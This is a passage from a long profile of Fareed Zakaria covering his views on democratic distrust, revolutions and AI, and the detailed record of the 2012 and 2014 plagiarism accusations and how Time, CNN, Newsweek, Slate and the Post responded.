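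In a GPS commentary that CNN broadcast on 26 October 2025, Zakaria cited a Pew survey of 23 countries in which a median of 58 per cent of adults were dissatisfied with how their democracy worked. He said that people also lost faith in government in the 1970s, but they thought it was incompetent and still wanted someone to enforce the rules. Now they think that the courts, the media and even elections are rigged. He compared them to sports fans who shout at the referee even though officiating is as accurate as ever. More transparency may not help, he argued, because it lets people see more of the bias they already suspect. In his view, Trump appeals to people who prefer an open partisan to a hypocrite who claims to be neutral.

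Zakaria also used a 2023 study by Sung In Kim and Peter Hall to explain why the right has gained more than the left. In the study, people who felt that life was unfair to them personally tended to choose right-wing populists, while those who thought society was unfair to others tended to choose left-wing ones. Zakaria thinks automation, migration and the loss of industry mostly produce the first feeling.

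Zakaria's remedy was "a rediscovery of trust", which comes close to restating the problem. He said clever managers and technocratic reforms would not solve it. But in 2003 he had proposed giving unelected experts more to do, and he did not explain what should replace that approach.

In *The Imperial Presidency*, a special that CNN previewed in April 2026, Zakaria traced the growth of presidential power to causes older than Trump. One is the "unitary executive theory", which lawyers in Ronald Reagan's Justice Department developed in the 1980s. They wanted to shrink a bureaucracy that Congress had lawfully created, and they argued that the president had complete control of the executive agencies, whatever the statutes said. Zakaria's concern fits rather awkwardly with his first book, in which he argued that presidents made the United States a great power by escaping the control of Congress.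 He was explaining their success, not recommending it, but he now regards much the same escape as a threat to American democracy.

### Revolutions that lasted

After *The Future of Freedom*, Zakaria wrote mostly about other subjects. In the short book *In Defense of a Liberal Education* (2015), he argued that students should learn to write, speak and think, not only train for a trade. He returned to liberty in *Age of Revolutions* (2024), where he asks why some societies absorb rapid change and others break under it.

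Zakaria argues that revolutions last when politics catches up with changes that have already happened in the economy and daily life. His first example is the Dutch, whose towns and provinces had long managed land and water together, and who had a large merchant class before they had a state of their own. The republic they built after revolting against Spain was decentralised, fairly tolerant and very rich. The backlash came in 1672, when France invaded and a mob in The Hague killed Johan de Witt, the republic's leading statesman. Power passed to William of Orange. In 1688 William crossed to England at the invitation of James II's opponents. England already had a strong Parliament and a commercial class, and it adopted Dutch methods of finance. Zakaria regards the settlement that followed as the start of a long period of gradual reform.

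France is his example of failure. Its revolutionaries tried to impose a modern society by decree on a country that was still mostly agrarian. They abolished feudal privileges, redrew the provinces and even replaced the calendar. The results were the Terror, Napoleon and the return of the monarchy.

The historian Steve Pincus had rejected this view of England fifteen years earlier in *1688: The First Modern Revolution*. He argued that the revolution was violent, popular and divisive, and that James II was also a moderniser, who was building a centralised state on the French model. If Pincus is right, the revolution was a struggle between two programmes of modernisation, with a great deal of bloodshed in Ireland and Scotland, and England differed much less clearly from France. The French case also complicates the argument, because radical reforms imposed from above by French armies seem to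 have worked in parts of Germany. The economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues found in 2011 that these areas later urbanised faster than the parts of Germany the armies had left alone.

The dictators of South Korea and Taiwan are also a problem for Zakaria's argument. He praised them in 2003 for preparing their countries for democracy, but they changed those countries from the top down and very quickly.

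Zakaria sees the same pattern today in globalisation, technology and identity. Trade and capital spread quickly across borders after the Cold War, and some places gained while others lost their factories. Digital technology changed work and weakened the local ties that might have helped people cope with the loss. Changes in the position of women and minorities, along with immigration and the decline of religion, made politics less about class and more about who belongs. Zakaria thinks voters increasingly divide over whether they want an open or a closed society. He advises liberals to go more slowly and to compromise, on immigration for example, because reforms that move faster than public opinion invite a backlash that may undo more than the reforms themselves.

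By the summer of 2026 Zakaria sounded less patient, arguing in a Washington Post column that liberalism must change radically to beat socialists and populists. The column appeared in Czech as *Aby liberalismus porazil socialisty a populisty, musí se radikálně změnit*. Socialists had just won a string of Democratic primaries in New York City, and Andy Burnham, who preached a "business-friendly socialism", was the favourite to become Britain's prime minister. Zakaria admitted that moderates had won many primaries elsewhere. Drawing on Adrian Wooldridge's history *The Revolutionary Center*, he recalled that liberals once attacked inherited privilege, monopolies, censorship and closed guilds. Now people identify liberalism with big universities, foundations, corporations and bureaucracies, and he thinks it will survive only if it again becomes a revolt against entrenched power.

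A revolt is hard to combine with the caution of *Age of Revolutions*. Liberals could do both by attacking their own institutions quickly and changing everyone else's lives slowly, but few politicians have tried that. There is an audience for the argument. The Toronto series Munk Debates listed "America's Liberal Reckoning" for 12 November 2026 in its *Munk Dialogue with Francis Fukuyama*. At an earlier event, its *Liberalism in Crisis Debate*, liberalism's opponents won with a swing of 14 per cent.

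### Artificial intelligence

AI is a small part of *Age of Revolutions*, which treats it as the newest of the technologies that unsettle people. The summary of Vox's podcast interview about the book, *Fareed Zakaria on our revolutionary moment*, gives AI more weight and pairs it with the backlash against liberal democracy.

Zakaria discussed artificial intelligence in a 2023 GPS special with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that year to speak freely about its dangers. Since then he has mostly asked questions. In October 2025 he asked the journalist Karen Hao whether the race between AI companies was a "testosterone fueled competition". Hao predicted that the investment bubble would burst. In April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public, he asked the writer Sebastian Mallaby who should decide on access if not the company. Mallaby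 wanted governments to step in.

In a speech at Bard College in May 2026, which CNN broadcast in part, Zakaria welcomed AI for curing diseases and solving problems. He worried that people would try to become like machines and optimise everything from their sleep to their networking. He said human intelligence matters because it comes with consciousness, morality and lived experience. Some of his evidence was poor. He said that machines still struggle to recognise a face in bad light, as a toddler can, but they have been good at this for years. He also compared the 20 watts that run a brain with the power needed to train an AI model, when the fairer comparison is with the power needed to run one.

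In September, Zakaria complained in a column in the Czech weekly Respekt, *AI nemusí být zlá. Co když bude nelidská?* ("AI need not be evil. What if it is inhuman?"), that debates about AI safety miss the point. If he means that a machine can do harm without malice, safety researchers have long made that argument. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of an AI that turns the world into paper clips.

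## The dispute over attribution and his standing as a thinker

Zakaria writes or talks about a different country or policy almost every week, so he depends heavily on other people's research. In 2012 and again in 2014, critics showed that he had used some of it without crediting the source, sometimes in another writer's words.

### August 2012

In a Time column dated 20 August 2012, Zakaria argued for gun control and cited *Gunfight* (2011), a history by the law professor Adam Winkler. The Harvard historian Jill Lepore had cited the same book in The New Yorker that April. The In These Times article *Edward Jay Epstein Thinks Fareed Zakaria's Plagiarism Is A-OK* sets the two passages side by side. Lepore wrote that "firearms have been regulated in the United States from the start", and Zakaria that "Guns were regulated in the U.S. from the earliest years of the Republic." After that the texts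 hardly differ. Her next sentence opens with "Laws banning the carrying of concealed weapons", his with "Laws that banned the carrying of concealed weapons". Both list the same ten states in the same order and finish with the same quotation from the governor of Texas in 1893, though Zakaria added "(Texas!)".

NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media, reported the overlap on 10 August. Zakaria apologised that day to Lepore, his editors and his readers for "a terrible mistake". Time suspended his column for a month, and CNN also suspended him because he had used similar excerpts in a post on its website. He had been the main speaker at Harvard's 2012 Commencement, according to Harvard Magazine's *Fareed Zakaria, international affairs commentator, penalized for plagiarism* (2012). Talking Points Memo's *Fareed Zakaria Takes Time Off From WaPo Column Amid Plagiarism Scandal* reported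 that, according to The Washington Post's communications director, he had chosen to take August off and there was "nothing problematic in his Post columns", although some later accounts say the Post suspended him too.

Time and CNN reinstated him on 16 August, six days after the apology. Myers (2012) printed their statements. Time had reviewed every column Zakaria wrote for it and called the overlap "an unintentional error and an isolated incident". CNN had reviewed his Sunday programmes, documentaries and blog posts and found "nothing that merited continuing the suspension", which leaves open whether it found lesser problems.

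According to Poynter, a journalism institute, he told viewers when he returned to the air on 26 August that he had prominently credited Winkler but should have cited Lepore too, and that the investigators had examined more than 50 pages of his research. He had told the New York Times earlier that he mixed up his handwritten notes on Lepore's essay with his notes on Winkler's book. That explanation is believable for a single column, because someone who copies out a passage by hand and later takes it for his own summary might well tidy it up in this way.

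Zakaria faced other complaints, some stronger than others. In 2009 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg had objected that Zakaria used quotations from Goldberg's interview with Benjamin Netanyahu without credit. Poynter's *Former Newsweek editor says his writing appeared under Zakaria's byline* reports that Jerry Adler, the former editor, said he had written a five-paragraph introduction that ran under Zakaria's name in 2010. The Post published an accusation by the writer Clyde Prestowitz that Zakaria had taken a quotation from him without credit in *The Post-American World*, but the book credited him in its endnotes. Prestowitz apologised, and the Post admitted that it should not have run the story, according to iMediaEthics' *Clyde Prestowitz Apologizes for Fareed Zakaria Claims, Issues Statement* (2012). On 21 August, Zakaria resigned from Yale's governing board, saying he no longer had time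 for it.

### Our Bad Media

On 19 August 2014, two people who called themselves @crushingbort and @blippoblappo posted twelve more examples on their blog, Our Bad Media. They were not journalists, but a month earlier their research had led BuzzFeed to fire Benny Johnson, a political editor. They searched for Zakaria's sentences on Google, followed up at a library, and posted the matching passages side by side. All twelve examples came from columns he had published before August 2012, so the reviews in the summer of 2012 should have caught them.

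The bloggers wrote with great scorn, and some of their charges had weak support. In *Fareed Zakaria Is Apparently Editing His Own Wikipedia To Remove Plagiarism Allegations*, @blippoblappo and @crushingbort relied on seven edits from a New York address, one of which changed the spelling of his mother's name. The textual comparisons are much better evidence.

Zakaria replied on the day of the first post. In *Fareed Zakaria's statement responding to the charges by two anonymous bloggers*, Zakaria (2014) described eleven of the examples as "all facts, not someone else's writing or opinions or expressions". He said he goes as close to the original source as he can, often does not credit government figures because they are public, and usually names the think tank behind a survey. The twelfth example was a remark by Richard Holbrooke that had also appeared in The New Yorker. Zakaria said Holbrooke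 had made the remark to him in person and agreed to let him quote it, an account that cannot be checked with Holbrooke, who died in 2010.

To illustrate his point, Zakaria said that hundreds of articles mention that the national debt tripled under Ronald Reagan. But *In the media* (2014), from Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, The Signpost, shows that his passage shared more than that fact with Wikipedia's article on Reaganomics. Both say that Reagan's average spending, 22.4 per cent of national output, was "well above" the average for 1971 to 2009, and both then say that the debt rose from $712 billion to about $2 trillion. Zakaria wrote "national debt" where Wikipedia had "public debt", and in his reply he said that Wikipedia was wrong. @blippoblappo and @crushingbort answered that $712 billion was the public debt, while the national debt, which includes what the government owes its own funds,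 was $909 billion. Zakaria would probably have noticed the difference if he had consulted the original figures.

Zakaria and the investor Peter Thiel gave the same wrong figure, which is harder to explain away than if the figure had been correct. In October 2011 Zakaria said on GPS that grain yields had grown by 126 per cent between 1950 and 1980, a few days after Thiel had used that number in National Review. The bloggers checked the government data and found an increase of about 86 per cent. Thiel had apparently mistaken the growth in total production for the growth in yields.

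Later posts dealt with *The Post-American World*. In an essay for the World Policy Journal, the journalist Karl Meyer had described the naval review for Queen Victoria's Diamond Jubilee, with "165 warships carrying 40,000 seamen and 3,000 guns". Zakaria's book describes "165 ships carrying forty thousand seamen and three thousand guns", then mentions the same fourteen foreign navies and the same Prussian prince on his downgraded battleship. According to the bloggers, the book's only reference to Meyer credits him with a quotation from Arnold Toynbee.

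They also accused Zakaria of lifting from Fawaz Gerges, a scholar of the Middle East at the London School of Economics. Zakaria had named Gerges in one of the two passages they compared, though not in the endnotes. Gerges rejected the charge and said he was "delighted that he has borrowed heavily from my work", quoted in The Daily Beast's *Can Fareed Zakaria Survive A Plagiarism Firestorm?*. Gerges's consent means that he was not wronged, but readers still could not tell whose sentences they were reading.

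In September the bloggers added examples from about two dozen episodes of GPS, including the schools special that had shared the Peabody Award. Some of these required "an expansive view of plagiarism", as Poynter (2014) put it, but others did not. Zakaria had opened a segment on Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian whistleblower who died in prison, by repeating the narration of a Dutch documentary word for word. A segment on Americans' short holidays, which closely followed an uncredited think-tank report, aired on 31 August 2014, twelve days after his denial.

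### What the outlets did

Newsweek, which had changed owners since Zakaria left, put a warning on his whole archive in September and asked readers to report problems, according to Poynter (2014). On 7 November it replaced the warning with notes on seven columns from 2001 to 2010 that it said "borrow extensively" from other sources without proper attribution. One source was a set of remarks by John Kerry, according to Beaujon (2014). Three days later Slate put a notice on Zakaria's 1998 column about the martini.

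Fred Hiatt, who edited the Post's opinion pages, had called the first accusations "reckless". In November the bloggers posted examples from six other Post columns, and he found the sourcing of five "problematic". NPR's *Washington Post To Add Editor's Notes To Fareed Zakaria Columns* (2014) reported that the Post put editor's notes on four of them. iMediaEthics' *4 Fareed Zakaria's columns for the Washington Post will get corrections* pointed out that the Post did not explain why its own 2012 review had missed the problems.

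Time, where Zakaria no longer worked, had not responded to the latest charges by mid-November, according to The Week's *Three major publications have acknowledged plagiarism by Fareed Zakaria*. CNN repeated a statement from August that it had "the highest confidence" in his work and had found nothing of concern since 2012. Neither CNN nor the Post suspended him.

### What counts as plagiarism

Newsweek, Slate and the Post all avoided the word "plagiarism" in their notes. Jacob Weisberg, the head of the Slate Group, thought even Slate's notice went too far. Zakaria had cited, praised and linked to the article he drew on, Max Rudin's history of the martini in American Heritage. Weisberg considered that generous for a light column and accused the bloggers of applying an academic standard to journalism. He said other writers had used his own work without credit more times than he could count,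 which annoyed him, but he considered it bad manners. Another defender told The Daily Beast that Zakaria had written as many as 400 pieces for Newsweek, which would put the faulty ones below 2 per cent. The true share could be higher, because reviewers can only count the borrowings they recognise.

In *Fareed Zakaria Didn't Plagiarize!* (2012), Epstein defended the gun column, arguing that the idea was Winkler's and that Zakaria had credited Winkler. Epstein was right about the idea but did not address the fact that the disputed sentences were Lepore's.

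Zakaria's accusers give more weight to the repetition than to any single case. Dylan Byers of Politico reviewed the examples in September 2014 with two journalism ethics specialists, Robert Drechsel and Kelly McBride. All three concluded that Zakaria had plagiarised, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *The wrongs of Fareed Zakaria*. Byers thought that most examples were misdemeanours on their own but together showed "an undeniable pattern of behavior". Much of it was "patchwriting", in which a writer keeps the structure of a source and changes some of the words.

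Michael Kinsley, Zakaria's old boss and friend, sided with the accusers more than one might expect. He disliked the bloggers' anonymity and compared them to the compilers of a McCarthy-era blacklist. But in *The Imitation Game* he also examined Zakaria's martini column, which gave the drink "an air of mystery and glamour" where Rudin had given it "a glamorous mystique". Kinsley argued that a writer may repeat a phrase by accident but can only disguise one on purpose, and concluded that Zakaria had gone "far too far". The inference about intent is weaker than Kinsley made it seem, because a writer who paraphrases in his notes and then forgets the source will also produce altered phrases. Zakaria sent Kinsley a memo that he found "often persuasive", but CNN would not let Kinsley quote it, so that defence has never been public.

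The disagreement is over what counts as plagiarism. The code of the Society of Professional Journalists, revised in September 2014, includes the rule "Never plagiarize. Always attribute." but does not define plagiarism. Time set a more exact standard when it suspended Zakaria. Its spokeswoman told Poynter (2012) that columnists' "views must not only be their own but their words as well". The Lepore and Meyer passages fail that standard. They also fit Weisberg's own description of plagiarism, which he told Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism has a plagiarism problem. But it's not the one you'd expect* (2014) involves taking "passages of prose and distinctive language".

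A 2011 Post column is a more borderline case. Zakaria cited an article by the economist Michael Spence but used 44 of its words without quotation marks. Hiatt said, correctly, that Zakaria was plainly not claiming Spence's idea as his own, but Time's rule still required quotation marks. An unsourced statistic on a television screen breaks the rule about attribution but not the one about copying words. Zakaria did plagiarise in some well-documented cases, but many of the other examples show only poor attribution.

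Editors had a practical reason to avoid the word "plagiarism". Norman Lewis, a journalism scholar, studied 76 newspaper cases from 1997 to 2006 and found that 43 of the offenders lost their jobs. Papers that called the offence plagiarism generally fired people, while those that used a milder term gave lighter penalties. Lewis favours defining plagiarism broadly and deciding the punishment separately.

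The punishments have been uneven. The Post suspended its reporter William Booth for three months without pay in 2013 over four sentences taken from a scientific journal, and CNN fired a news editor, Marie-Louise Gumuchian, for repeated plagiarism in May 2014. Hiatt's reason for leniency was that all the faulty Post columns predated August 2012, when Zakaria admitted the problem and promised to cut his commitments. CNN could not give the same reason, because several of the GPS examples came after that date.

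### In tune with the moment

The bloggers' examples are mostly data, anecdotes and scene-setting, and do not involve the theory in *From Wealth to Power* or the argument about illiberal democracy. They still affect his reputation, because much of what readers value in Zakaria is his skill at combining other people's findings. Washingtonian's *How Fareed Zakaria Defeated the Media Reporters* (2016) notes that the epigraph of *In Defense of a Liberal Education* includes the line "The world henceforth will be run by synthesizers". Readers of a synthesis need to know where its parts came from so that they can catch errors, such as a wrong figure for grain yields.

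Admirers praise Zakaria's range and independence. Henry Kissinger told New York magazine in 2003 that he had "a first-class mind" and enjoyed contradicting conventional wisdom. David Shribman wrote in The Boston Globe that he might have more range and insight than any other public thinker in the West. But in 2011 The New Republic put him on a list of overrated thinkers and found "something suspicious" in a man "always so perfectly in tune with the moment". A year earlier Leon Wieseltier, the magazine's literary editor, had called him a "consummate spokesman" for the pieties of Barack Obama's White House, referring to his views on Iran.

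Zakaria calls himself a centrist and says his job is to explain events, not to root for a team. He supported Obama in the 2008 primaries and general election, and in 2009 Forbes listed him among the 25 most influential liberals in the American media. But he also praised Donald Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airbase in April 2017 as the moment Trump "became president of the United States", and in July 2022 he told Democrats they had moved too far left on cultural issues.

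The New Republic's charge is harder to judge. Zakaria's record on Iraq supports it, since he backed the invasion when most Americans did and turned against the occupation as it went wrong. But he went against majority opinion on two other occasions. In July 2010 the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, opposed plans for an Islamic centre near the site of the World Trade Center. In August, when about two-thirds of Americans were against the centre, Zakaria returned a prize the League had given him in 2005, along with the $10,000 that came with it. In "The New China Scare", published in early 2020, he criticised the alarm about China that leaders of both parties had already embraced.

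Prominent people shared his position both times. New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, had defended the Islamic centre, and about a hundred scholars and former officials had signed an open letter in July 2019 against treating China as an enemy. Zakaria seems willing to contradict the public and politicians but less often the foreign-policy establishment, although his 1997 article on elections annoyed the Clinton administration. This is closer to Sleeper's complaint, in *Fareed Zakaria's Problem*, about powerful people "whose policies he so often and so smoothly defends". Salon's *Fareed Zakaria's real sins* (2014) likewise treated the plagiarism as secondary to his "hunger to advise the rich and powerful".

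Neither dispute has damaged his standing much. Washingtonian attributed his survival to distinguished defenders and anonymous accusers, and Hiatt told the magazine that readers "would have lost out" had the Post overreacted. The International Center for Journalists gave Zakaria an award for excellence in journalism in 2020. *CNN Clips and More*, on his website, lists interviews from November 2025 to January 2026 with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Jon Stewart and The Free Press, whose audiences hold very different views.
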